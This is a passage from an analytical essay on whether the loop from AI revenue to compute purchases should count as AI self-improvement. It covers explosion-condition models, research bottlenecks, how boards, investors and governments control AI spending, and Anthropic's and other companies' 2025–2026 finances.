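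The simplified condition helps explain the result. Software research contributes 1 and 5% automation elsewhere adds about 0.33, for a total of 1.33. Hardware research accounts for 0.25 of that 0.33, and the economic loop for less than 0.08. The six-year result therefore assumes that AI has already taken over software research, and isn't a forecast of when that will happen.

### One company's revenue as output

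Cunningham and colleagues build on this work and show that output in their model can mean either the gross domestic product (GDP) of a whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. A company can usually buy more chips without pushing up their price much, whereas an entire economy needs more factories and power stations to produce more chips. A company can also gain revenue by taking customers from a rival, which speeds up its own loop and slows the rival's. Progress at one company could therefore accelerate long before AI had much effect on GDP.

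Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration has three parts. Cunningham and colleagues use subscripted symbols for the elasticities, but single letters make the condition easier to follow:

| Letter | Percentage change that the elasticity measures |
|---|---|
| a | Pace of algorithmic improvement, from 1% higher existing algorithmic efficiency |
| b | Pace of algorithmic improvement, from 1% higher AI capabilities |
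| c | AI capabilities, from 1% higher algorithmic efficiency |
| y | Output or revenue, from 1% higher AI capabilities |
| t | AI capabilities, from 1% more training compute |
| d | AI capabilities, from 1% more data |
| e | Pace of algorithmic improvement, from 1% more compute for experiments |
| k | Pace of algorithmic improvement, from 1% more compute for running AI researchers |

Suppose AI capabilities rise by 1%. In the core loop, better AI researchers raise the pace of algorithmic improvement by b%. The resulting rise in algorithmic efficiency can make further improvements easier or harder to find. Let a be the percentage effect of each 1% rise in efficiency on further improvement, positive if improvements get easier to find and negative if they get harder. The total percentage rise in efficiency, x, is then b + ax, so x = b/(1 − a). Each 1% rise in efficiency raises capabilities by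 c%, so the core loop raises capabilities by a further bc/(1 − a)%. The term 1 − a measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as the 3.1 did for the ordinary economy.

The same 1% rise in capabilities also raises revenue by y%. Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute and data grow one-for-one with output, which sets the financing response to 1. The company therefore has y% more training compute and data, which makes its next model y(t + d)% better.

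The company also gets y% more research compute. This raises the pace of improvement by y(e + k) per cent. After the effects on efficiency and capabilities, this loop brings back yc(e + k)/(1 − a) per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is greater than 1:

bc/(1 − a) + y(t + d) + yc(e + k)/(1 − a) > 1

This form of the condition applies when a and the middle part are both below 1, because either could otherwise produce acceleration on its own. If better AI earned no extra revenue, y would be zero and only the core loop would remain. With invented values, a core loop of 0.7 would fade out by itself but would accelerate if the other two parts added 0.2 each.

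The middle part involves no research by AI. A company could keep the same methods, train a larger model on more data, sell it and use the revenue to train a larger one still. Cunningham and colleagues point out that higher output alone could produce acceleration this way. The company's AI would be getting better because its earlier AI had earned money, and a model of AI research alone would leave this out. Someone who strictly excludes money from the loop would still call this a successful business that does no automated research.

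Money may also add very little to the loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. If AI became superb at tuning its own training code but no better at anything customers wanted, b would be high, y would be close to zero, and leaving out money would do no harm. Anyone who wants to count money therefore has to show that the improvements that help AI research also help sell AI.

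### Doesn't every industry reinvest its revenue?

A steel company sells steel, buys better furnaces with the proceeds and makes more steel. Nobody calls this self-improvement or expects it to lead to runaway growth. If AI laboratories are also just reinvesting their revenue, their loop may not be special.

The usual reply is that the steel company can double its output by buying more furnaces, but it still needs people to find new ways of making steel. An AI laboratory can use the same kind of chip to serve customers and to run AI researchers, so the capital it buys does some of the research. The 0.1 measured capital's contribution to research in the ordinary economy, and automation would increase that contribution.

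Anthropic's spending shows how much of a laboratory's capital can go into research. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

But this estimate doesn't show how much of the research the chips did. A chip that runs an experiment designed by a person is more like a telescope than an astronomer. Doubling the number of telescopes won't double the number of discoveries unless there are enough astronomers to decide where to point them and interpret the images. Other industries also buy expensive research equipment. AI would differ from them if a large amount of its compute replaced researchers.

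Cunningham and colleagues label these uses e (experiments) and k (running AI researchers). They found no data on how much of the laboratories' R&D spending goes on running AI researchers, or how fast that amount is growing. The reply is sound in principle, but without this data outsiders can't tell how far AI laboratories have moved away from the ordinary pattern. The reply will become more convincing if AI takes over research decisions as well as coding.

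### When one task holds up the rest

A bottleneck could stop the explosion even if funding continued. Suppose a research project has 100 tasks that people must do one after another, each taking one day. If AI learns to do 90 of them almost instantly, the project takes ten days instead of 100. After that, making the AI faster or buying more chips hardly helps, because people still need ten days to do the other tasks.

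The explosion condition above doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that AI's share of the work keeps the same weight as AI gets cheaper and more plentiful. If researchers can't substitute AI for the remaining human tasks, those tasks will take up a growing share of the time and cost. AI could then do 90% of the tasks and have little effect on how fast research accelerates from there.

Davidson and colleagues answer that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as task automation advances fast enough. In the example, if AI takes over five of the ten remaining tasks, the project takes five days. Automating half of the rest would double the speed again. Research keeps speeding up if AI keeps taking over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, but stalls if the last few are too hard to automate. This addresses the objection, but it depends on a rate of automation that nobody can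 yet measure well and that a larger budget may not be enough to achieve.

Something similar can happen with algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI improves only one of two processes that a model needs. If each process uses half the compute, cutting one's compute to almost nothing will only double overall efficiency. The spurt then ends unless AI also starts to improve the other process. Some methods also have a ceiling. Code that already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance can become at most twice as efficient.

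Money can remove some bottlenecks much more easily than others. A laboratory with rising revenue can buy more chips for experiments, but offering higher salaries won't do much within a year to increase the number of people who can judge which ideas are promising. Being able to buy chips matters because a shortage of experimental compute is one of the main reasons to expect progress to stall on a fixed stock of chips, however many AI researchers those chips could run. Cunningham and colleagues say that evidence on how well research labour can replace experimental compute is inconclusive, so it is unclear how much continued acceleration would depend on new money.

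## The case for treating finance as an input that people control

Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that compute grows one-for-one with revenue summarises what boards, investors and lenders usually do. Any of them could act differently, and the third position on money and AI R&D is based on this fact. Its supporters accept that the loop from revenue to chips to better AI is real, and they want forecasts to include it. But they don't call it AI improving itself, because it continues only if people agree to pay.

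On this view, a claim about automation should come with a separate statement about money. Larkfield could report that AI agents did all its research this year, and that its compute doubled after the board approved a $2 billion lease. An official who read both statements would know that human scientists no longer set the pace of research, but that people could still slow it by refusing the next lease.

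Published work contains several parts of this position. Cunningham and colleagues give training compute and human labour as examples of outside inputs, although their economic model lets compute grow with revenue. They also distinguish the research AI could do from the research it does, since a company may keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption. The same distinction applies to finance, where software might be able to place every order for chips while a board still insists on approving each one.

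Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that if compute stays scarce, laboratories will still divide it among research projects through bureaucracy and office politics, which seems much harder to automate than coding. Getting outsiders to pay for more chips involves even more people than dividing the chips a laboratory already has.

### Approving a purchase and switching off an agent

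The problem with this position is that people can refuse almost anything. A manager at Larkfield could switch off the research agents this afternoon, which would be quicker than cancelling a data centre. If money doesn't count as part of AI self-improvement because people can refuse to provide it, then the agents' research doesn't seem to count either.

Unlike the research, a purchase doesn't happen unless a person acts. If all forty people at Larkfield went on holiday for a month, the agents would carry on running experiments unless somebody stopped them, but nobody would sign the next lease.

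This difference depends on a company's rules, so it could disappear. Larkfield's board might adopt a standing order to spend 60% of each month's revenue on chips rented from a supplier that accepts orders automatically. The loop would then keep going during the holiday. The board could still cancel the order, but it would have no more control over the purchases than the manager has over the agents. A laboratory that calls its finance "human-controlled" should therefore say who approved which spending, and whether the money would have been spent without that approval.

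### How much compute to order before the demand arrives

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a laboratory has to order compute long before it knows how much customers will buy, because building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two.

Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he relied on this growth to order compute costing $1 trillion a year from the end of 2027, and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy (also reported in Fortune, 2026).

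He was more confident about the technology than about the revenue. His hunch was that AI equal to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre would arrive within a year or two. Trillions in revenue might take another year or two, or conceivably five. Even if AI invented a cure for every disease, the cures would still need to be manufactured and approved by regulators. He pointed out that COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone.

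Amodei also gave Patel a simplified model of the industry, which can be used to compare a $1 trillion order with a $300 billion one. In his model, half the compute serves customers and half goes to research, and each dollar of serving compute supports $3 of revenue. The table leaves out salaries and other non-compute costs, and assumes that the laboratory pays for its chips even when they are idle.

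| What customers want to spend per year at the end of 2027 | Result with $1 trillion of compute a year | Result with $300 billion of compute a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (growth stays tenfold) | Breaks even | $150 billion surplus |
| $250 billion (growth is fivefold) | $750 billion loss | $50 billion loss |
| $100 billion (tenfold growth comes a year late) | $900 billion loss | $200 billion loss |

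In the top row, the smaller order lets the laboratory serve only $450 billion of the $1 trillion that customers want to spend. The laboratory turns away more than half its business and still finishes with more money, but it has only $150 billion of research compute a year instead of $500 billion.

Amodei doubts that the additional research compute would be worth the risk. He said that once a laboratory spends about $50 billion a year on research compute, each further dollar improves the model by less. Raising research from 50% to 70% of total compute provides only 1.4 times as much research compute, and the money might do more good spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

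Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough to do well in "pretty strong upside worlds", though not enough for another full tenfold rise. Growth was then even faster and, by Anthropic's account, demand exceeded its compute. If cautious orders contributed to that shortage, then a human decision slowed the loop. A shortage of chips may also have contributed, and he told Patel that the world couldn't produce the largest orders they discussed.

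Customers also influence how much research a laboratory does, usually without knowing it. Amodei explained that a laboratory first chooses its total compute, and demand then largely determines how it is split between customers and research. Higher demand than expected leaves less compute for research, while lower demand leaves more but causes the company to lose money. So people control the budget in the sense that it depends on their choices, but no single person has to be in charge of the result.

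### Microsoft slows down

Microsoft reconsidered its spending while demand for AI was still rising. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, estimates that Microsoft accounted for more than 60% of new leases of ready-to-use data-centre capacity from the start of 2023 to mid-2024. By late 2024 the company was spending more in one quarter than it had once spent in a year. People who worked with its finance chief, Amy Hood, told Bloomberg that she distrusted the internal projections and slowed the spending (*Microsoft CFO’s AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears*, 2026).

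Outsiders learned of the change on February 21, 2025, when the brokerage TD Cowen told clients what it had heard from Microsoft's suppliers. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reports that Microsoft had cancelled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" in the US, let agreements for more than a gigawatt expire, and walked away from several deals of about 100 megawatts each. TD Cowen suspected that Microsoft had too much capacity but stressed that this was its own interpretation. The following Monday it offered a different explanation, that OpenAI was moving to other suppliers such as Oracle.

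In March, TD Cowen estimated that Microsoft had abandoned 2 gigawatts of data center projects over six months, roughly as much as all the compute OpenAI had in 2025. It attributed this mainly to Microsoft's decision not to support more of OpenAI's training, according to *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu and Lamba, 2025). *Microsoft Pulls Back on Data Centers From Chicago to Jakarta* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that Microsoft had also halted talks or delayed sites in Indonesia, the UK, Australia and three US states.

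Microsoft itself confirmed a smaller retreat in April, when it said it would not go ahead for now with $1 billion of data centres at three sites in Licking County, Ohio. According to the construction magazine ENR, two of the sites would be used for farming instead. But Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it still planned to spend more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure that financial year. Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities quoted by Data Center Dynamics (2025), thought the February cancellations looked like "business as usual" for a company of that size. The evidence fits a slower expansion better than a cut in total spending.

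OpenAI could find replacements. In January 2025, Microsoft had agreed to let it use rival cloud providers, and OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank had announced a venture to spend at least $100 billion on data centres. TD Cowen found that Google had taken over the abandoned capacity outside the US and Meta had taken it over inside the US. Hood's decision seems to have changed which companies got the data centres much more than how many the industry had.

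### Alphabet's shareholders and Meta's founder

On July 22, 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its planned capital expenditure for the year by $15 billion, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Sales at its cloud business had grown 82%, and its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said demand was still growing faster than investment. But the company's free cash flow for the quarter, the cash left after operating costs and capital expenditure, was negative for the first time, at minus $5.9 billion. Sophia and Cai (2026) report in *Google increases capex forecast again after cloud-driven quarterly beat* that the shares were mostly flat that evening until Ashkenazi announced the new figure, and then fell about 3%. Jander (2026) reports in *Google Raises Capex, Wall Street Sells* that they were down more than 7% the next day.

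The timing suggests that the spending plan worried investors, but they had other reasons to sell. Profit per share was slightly below forecasts, and Google's next flagship model was late. Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026) found no clear explanation and offered the spending plan as one guess. Some shareholders may have objected less to the cost of AI than to how little Google had achieved with the money.

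Alphabet kept to its plan. On October 28 it reported third-quarter capital expenditure of $51.4 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that Ashkenazi said she expected spending to "increase significantly in 2027". The shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, though disappointing advertising sales probably contributed.

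A falling share price doesn't take money out of a company, because another investor pays the seller. It matters more when the company wants to sell new shares, as Alphabet did that quarter, raising $12.4 billion. But IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) puts Alphabet's cash and marketable securities at $265.1 billion, enough to cover a shortfall of $9.1 billion a quarter for about seven years. Shareholders can make Alphabet's expansion harder by selling, but they would struggle to stop it.

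Meta's budget is also under human control, but its shareholders have even less influence over it because the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made investors doubt the value of heavy AI spending by offering a capable model at much lower cost. Meta nevertheless pledged to spend as much as $65 billion that year. Zuckerberg can also cut spending. According to TD Cowen, Meta let preliminary data-centre agreements lapse during an earlier cutback, as Microsoft did in 2025.

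Investors in a private laboratory can get more influence by attaching conditions before they pay. Suppose investors promise Larkfield $10 billion, half now and half when its annual revenue reaches $4 billion. If revenue reaches only $3.5 billion, the investors can withhold the second half, pay it anyway or demand better terms. The condition might also reduce research before the investors withhold any money, because managers would have a reason to move chips from experiments to serving paying customers. If the second half depended on passing a safety test instead, managers would have a reason to spend more on safety.

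### Whether rivals leave any choice

Competition may make the power to refuse worth very little. If Google and Meta take every lease that Microsoft gives up, Microsoft's caution helps its rivals train better models and win its customers. Babu and Lamba report that executives at Microsoft and Meta defended their spending in early 2025 as crucial to staying competitive. When analysts asked in July 2026 whether Google could keep up, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it was putting much of its compute into training its next model. By October, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), investors in the sector feared both spending too much and falling behind by spending too little.

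Patel put a version of this argument to Amodei, who had asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring substantially more than spending $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain. He also expects companies to push up one another's research budgets, and said a laboratory that stopped training new models would fall behind and lose its customers.

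The pressure to invest could become strongest just when human control matters most. Cunningham and colleagues think that if self-sustaining acceleration were feasible, buying more compute and data would probably bring high returns, which would attract still more investment. A company's board may be able to turn down a 10% return but find it almost impossible to turn down a 100% return that its rivals are about to collect.

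Still, companies facing the same rivals have made different choices. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors, and he suspected that some of them had never worked out the risks on a spreadsheet. He has an interest in presenting his caution as wisdom, but if competition alone determined spending, companies' budgets would differ little. He also pointed out that a rival that orders too much might go bankrupt first, so matching every order isn't necessarily the safest choice.

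Managers also have some freedom if Amodei is right about the market. He expects it to resemble what economists call a Cournot equilibrium, in which a small number of firms each choose how much to produce, given what the others produce. Competition in such a market doesn't drive profits down to zero. A profitable company can afford to give up some revenue or spend a little less than its rivals, at least for a while, whereas even a small loss of sales could threaten a company that makes no profit.

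Other people can also change the conditions under which companies compete. Suppose two laboratories each spend $100 billion a year only because the other does. Neither can safely cut its budget to $50 billion alone, but they could agree to cut together without either falling behind the other. Each would need to verify that the other was keeping the agreement, and a third laboratory could spoil it by refusing to join.

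Lenders could have a similar effect without any agreement among the companies. If borrowing became much more expensive, every laboratory that relied on loans would have to reconsider its plans at about the same time. After Alphabet's July results, Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told Reuters that investors would tolerate the spending while revenue kept accelerating, but that "capital has a real cost again". A credit squeeze would affect companies unequally, though, because Alphabet could draw on its savings, while a laboratory that depended on new loans might have to cancel orders.

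Governments can block a purchase altogether. On June 9, 2026, Seattle's city council voted unanimously to stop accepting applications for large data centres for a year. The pause applies to those above 20 megavolt-amperes of electrical capacity, roughly the load of 16,000 homes, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), a critical opinion piece. Axios' *Seattle weighs pause on large data centers* (2026) reports that the idea came up after four companies proposed five facilities needing up to 369 megawatts. Amodei guessed that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, which would make the Seattle proposals about 3% of that year's construction.

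Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion had been cancelled over three years. That is less than half of what Alphabet alone planned to spend in 2026, and some of the developers presumably built elsewhere. Companies would find a national law harder to avoid than a city's, but they could still look for sites abroad.

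### Slowing AI through money or through research

Withholding money for new data centres is a slow way to hold back AI. A data centre takes a year or two to build, so refusing to fund one in 2026 mainly affects how much compute a laboratory has in 2027 or 2028. Its researchers, human or AI, can keep using the chips they already have. If Eth and Davidson are right that better software might be enough for an intelligence explosion, it could happen before the unfunded data centre would have opened.

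A small budget cut might not slow a laboratory much either. If Amodei is right about diminishing returns, a laboratory that loses a fifth of its research compute loses less than a fifth of its progress, since its managers would presumably drop the least promising experiments first. Anyone who wanted to slow a laboratory substantially through its budget would need to cut deeply or stop its compute from growing for several years.

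Restricting research can work much faster. OpenAI's restriction on its Astra model in August 2026 took effect within about a week, and no investor had to withdraw money. But most of the chips went to other models, so the restriction changed what OpenAI was researching more than how much compute it used.

An advantage of controlling AI development through money is that outsiders can do it without understanding the research. A bank can decline a loan, and a city can reject a building. Limits on the research itself are much harder to enforce from outside, because inspectors would have to know what is running on the chips and tell forbidden experiments from permitted ones.

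Rules about releasing models can reduce a laboratory's revenue even if they aren't financial rules. If a regulator makes a laboratory wait six months before selling a new model, the laboratory loses six months of revenue from it. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if progress still depends on growing compute, even minor obstacles to deployment will slow revenue growth and later expansion. However, the laboratory could still use the unreleased model for its own research, and investors might cover the lost revenue if they expected the delay to end.

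## Who pays for the computing power: customers or investors

If customers pay most of a laboratory's bills, a better model leads fairly directly to more chips. If investors pay most of them, the number of chips depends on what investors think the models will earn one day. The laboratory's accounts can help tell these cases apart, because every dollar it spends has to come from somewhere:

spending + increase in savings = gross profit from products + equity + debt + supplier credit

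Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of serving paying customers. Spending is everything else the laboratory pays for, including research compute and salaries. Equity is money from selling shares, and debt is money from lenders. Supplier credit is money or compute that a supplier advances to a laboratory that buys from it. The equation includes savings because laboratories often raise money long before they spend it.

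Suppose Larkfield collects $5 billion from customers and spends $2 billion serving them, which leaves a gross profit of $3 billion. If it spends another $10 billion on research and everything else, the gross profit covers 30% of that spending. The other $7 billion has to come from investors, lenders, suppliers or savings.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. US rules require such a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, so the 2025 figures are more reliable than most figures about AI companies. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2026 figures come from unaudited interim accounts.

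According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025 and had revenue of $4.6 billion. Even if it had spent all of that revenue on compute, it could have paid only 63% of the bill. In the first half of 2026, its revenue of $16.3 billion was almost twice its compute bill.

To complete the equation for 2025, we also need the cost of serving customers and Anthropic's total expenses. Epoch AI derived both from projections Anthropic made near the end of that year, which The Information reported. Anthropic called the projections "optimistic", but Epoch expects them to be close to the final results.

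| Billions of dollars | 2025 (projected) | First half of 2026 (unaudited) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 | 16.3 |
| Cost of serving customers | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Gross profit | 1.8 | 13.9 |
| All other spending | 7.0 | 14.6 |
| Gap for other sources to fill | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Share of other spending that products fund | 26% | 95% |

Anthropic's products went from funding about a quarter of its other spending to nearly all of it. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was 2.3 times as high.

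Fortune (2025) reported a smaller gap for 2025, citing forecasts that Anthropic would use $2.8 billion more cash than it took in. But that sum plus revenue of $4.6 billion would barely have covered the compute bill, leaving almost nothing for salaries. The forecast may have been too optimistic, customers may have paid in advance, or some bills may not have been due yet. The estimate of about a quarter seems safer.

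Anthropic's cash figures for 2026 look better than its accounts, probably because the accounts include non-cash expenses such as shares given to staff. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half and capital expenditure took $482 million, leaving a surplus of about $3.45 billion. Not all of this cash came from customers. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash, most of which investors had supplied.

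Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter, covering about 97% of its operating costs and leaving an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo quotes the company as blaming the loss mainly on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts.

These short-term rentals are the fastest form of the economic feedback loop. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic rents more capacity when demand exceeds what it has reserved. Customer demand can therefore lead the company to add compute within months, although each dollar buys less compute this way.

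Anthropic's much larger net loss doesn't belong in this calculation. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts that loss at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94.3 billion of it was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could exchange for shares had become more valuable.

### The money in the bank

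By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from outsiders and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had spent only $9.4 billion more than it had earned since its founding. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's operations consumed cash in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so investors' money kept the company going in those years.

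Anthropic kept raising money after customers had started to cover its costs. Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion share sale in September 2025, and another in May 2026 raised $65 billion. The IPO followed in November 2026. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports from the final prospectus that 980 million shares were sold at $83 each, for a total of $81.34 billion. Some of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Anthropic had also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

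The IPO raised about as much as a year of Anthropic's sales. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) gives the company's run rate as $81 billion on October 31, up $10 billion in a month. Anthropic can almost pay its current bills from sales, so it would have little immediate use for the IPO money unless it expected much larger bills.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to buy

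Those larger bills come from contracts for compute that suppliers will deliver over many years. The table compares these contracts with Anthropic's annualised revenue. The comparison is rough because the first two totals in the last column add minimum purchases to leases that had not yet begun, while the third is the total that Anthropic disclosed.

| Time | Annualised revenue | Commitments, mostly for compute |
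|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $10 billion | About $105 billion |
| Mid-2026 | About $46 billion | About $587 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | $81 billion | $900.9 billion |

The commitments were between 10 and 13 times annualised revenue on all three dates. This is consistent with compute spending rising in line with revenue, but it could also mean that the company and its suppliers extended the same optimistic growth forecast each time. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between two versions of the prospectus.

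Most of these bills are not due soon. Observer reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year ending September 30, 2027, and that much of the rest extends through 2045. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the slightly earlier total of $895.4 billion before the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion of that total is in arrangements that can be ended or that depend on conditions not yet met.

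If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, it would have about $10 billion left after paying the $70.7 billion. Marketing and payments to sales partners took about 20% of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, they would take $16 billion a year, leaving Anthropic about $6 billion short before it paid for salaries or any extra compute. But a few more months like October would close that gap, and Anthropic's savings could cover it for years.

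Paying the later bills depends much more on growth. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then rose 47% in the third. If customers already have most of the coding help they want, the next rise could be much smaller.

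OpenAI's finances are harder to assess because it has filed for an IPO only confidentially and has postponed the sale until 2027, so there is no public prospectus. Its finance chief put annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, but that figure is now out of date. By December 2025, OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion, according to Fortune.

OpenAI expected to spend $856 billion on compute through 2030 and to burn nearly $280 billion of cash, according to press reports in September 2026. Neither figure comes from published accounts, so both are unconfirmed. If they cover the same years, they imply that OpenAI expects customers to provide at least $576 billion, or about two-thirds of the compute bill. Customers would have to provide more than that to cover salaries and other costs as well.

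Customers pay most of the bill in that forecast, but investors would have to make up any shortfall. If customers brought in a fifth less than $576 billion and OpenAI didn't cut its spending, it would need another $115 billion from outside, raising its cash burn by 41%, from $280 billion to $395 billion.

### How much of the compute is for research

Spending on compute covers both research and running models for users, so revenue that covers this spending doesn't necessarily pay for better AI. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for released models made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

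In 2026, Epoch published a breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It divided each company's operating expenses into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, although it couldn't separate out staff at Anthropic. For Anthropic in 2025, it used a reported $4.1 billion for training models and estimated the cost of serving them at about $2.7 billion, based on a reported gross margin of 40%. On these figures, research made up 60% of Anthropic's compute spending. Epoch's total of $6.8 billion is reasonably close to the $7.3 billion in the prospectus.

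The prospectus has newer figures. Tom's Hardware estimates that two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from about 52% a year earlier. The share spent on serving paying customers fell from 44% to 27%. Anthropic's compute bill rose by $6.6 billion between the two periods, and about 71% of the increase went to research and internal use.

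Research took a growing share of Anthropic's compute even though customer demand exceeded what the company could supply. This is a little surprising, because Amodei told Patel that higher demand than expected leaves less compute for research. Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose the split. Managers may have reserved compute for research, or more efficient methods may have let the company serve many more customers with the same chips.

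One likely reason Anthropic could afford so much research is that it earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving in the first half of 2026, compared with $3 in Amodei's simplified model. At Anthropic's ratio, a laboratory can spend twice as much on research compute as on serving and still have money left for other costs.

### The hyperscalers pay first

Anthropic's capital expenditure was small because it rents almost all its compute. Others must pay for the buildings and chips before any rent comes in. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun to buy some chips and equip dedicated data centres itself, which would put more of that upfront cost on its own books.

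Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to press tallies, before Alphabet raised its plan. Alphabet still funds most of its capital expenditure from its existing businesses. Its third-quarter capital expenditure of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion imply that its operations brought in $42.3 billion, or 82% of that expenditure. The other 18% had to come from savings, new shares or borrowing.

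Much of Alphabet's operating cash comes from advertisers. They are customers rather than investors, but most of them aren't buying AI. A shoe shop that pays for search advertisements, for example, helps fund data centres for Claude. This money doesn't depend on whether last year's AI sold well, so it helps fund AI progress from outside the economic feedback loop.

Revenue from existing businesses no longer covers the full cost of computing power. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from new shares, and that SpaceX had agreed to a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. It also reports that AI and technology shares fell worldwide as investors grew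 uneasy about the debt behind the boom.

The $725 billion can't be divided neatly into cash, bonds, leases and private loans. A company that earns $40 billion and borrows $10 billion puts all of it into the same accounts, then uses those accounts to pay for data centres, dividends and share purchases. The calculation for Alphabet shows how much its operations could have paid for, but it doesn't identify which dollars bought the chips.

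Private lenders sometimes pay for a particular set of chips, which makes the money easier to trace. Hindustan Times describes a deal called Big Sky, in which a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion, bought chips and rented them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom backed most of the debt. In October 2026, Broadcom announced a second such deal, worth $63 billion. Anthropic's rent is supposed to repay the lenders in these deals, though Anthropic isn't the borrower.

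Hyperscaler spending is also a poor measure of how much compute AI laboratories get. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably isn't used for the most advanced models. The $70.7 billion in rent that Anthropic owes over a year is about a tenth of the hyperscalers' $725 billion in spending. The comparison is rough because rent is different from construction spending, and some of Anthropic's rent goes to smaller suppliers. If the laboratories' revenue fell sharply, the hyperscalers would lose important customers but would still have other uses for many of their chips.

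### A dollar from Amazon to Anthropic and back

Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it compute and sells its models. Bloomberg, as quoted by Hindustan Times, reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. In return for compute, Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses what it has reserved.

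Suppose Amazon invests one dollar in Anthropic in exchange for a note that can turn into shares. The note is an asset, so Amazon doesn't record an expense. When Anthropic pays the dollar back to Amazon to rent chips, Amazon records a dollar of cloud revenue.

Suppose the chips, electricity and staff for that dollar of compute cost Amazon 70 cents. Amazon reports a profit of 30 cents. But the dollar it received is the same dollar it paid out, so it ends up with 70 cents less cash and a note with a face value of one dollar. In effect, it has swapped 70 cents' worth of computing for a stake in Anthropic, and nobody outside the two companies has paid anything.

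When a business buys Claude through its Amazon account, it pays Amazon, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Sales through cloud marketplaces like this made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, so the cloud companies may keep as much as a third of these sales, although some of those fees went to other partners. If Amazon keeps 30 cents of a customer's dollar, Anthropic gets 70 cents, which it can spend on renting chips from Amazon.

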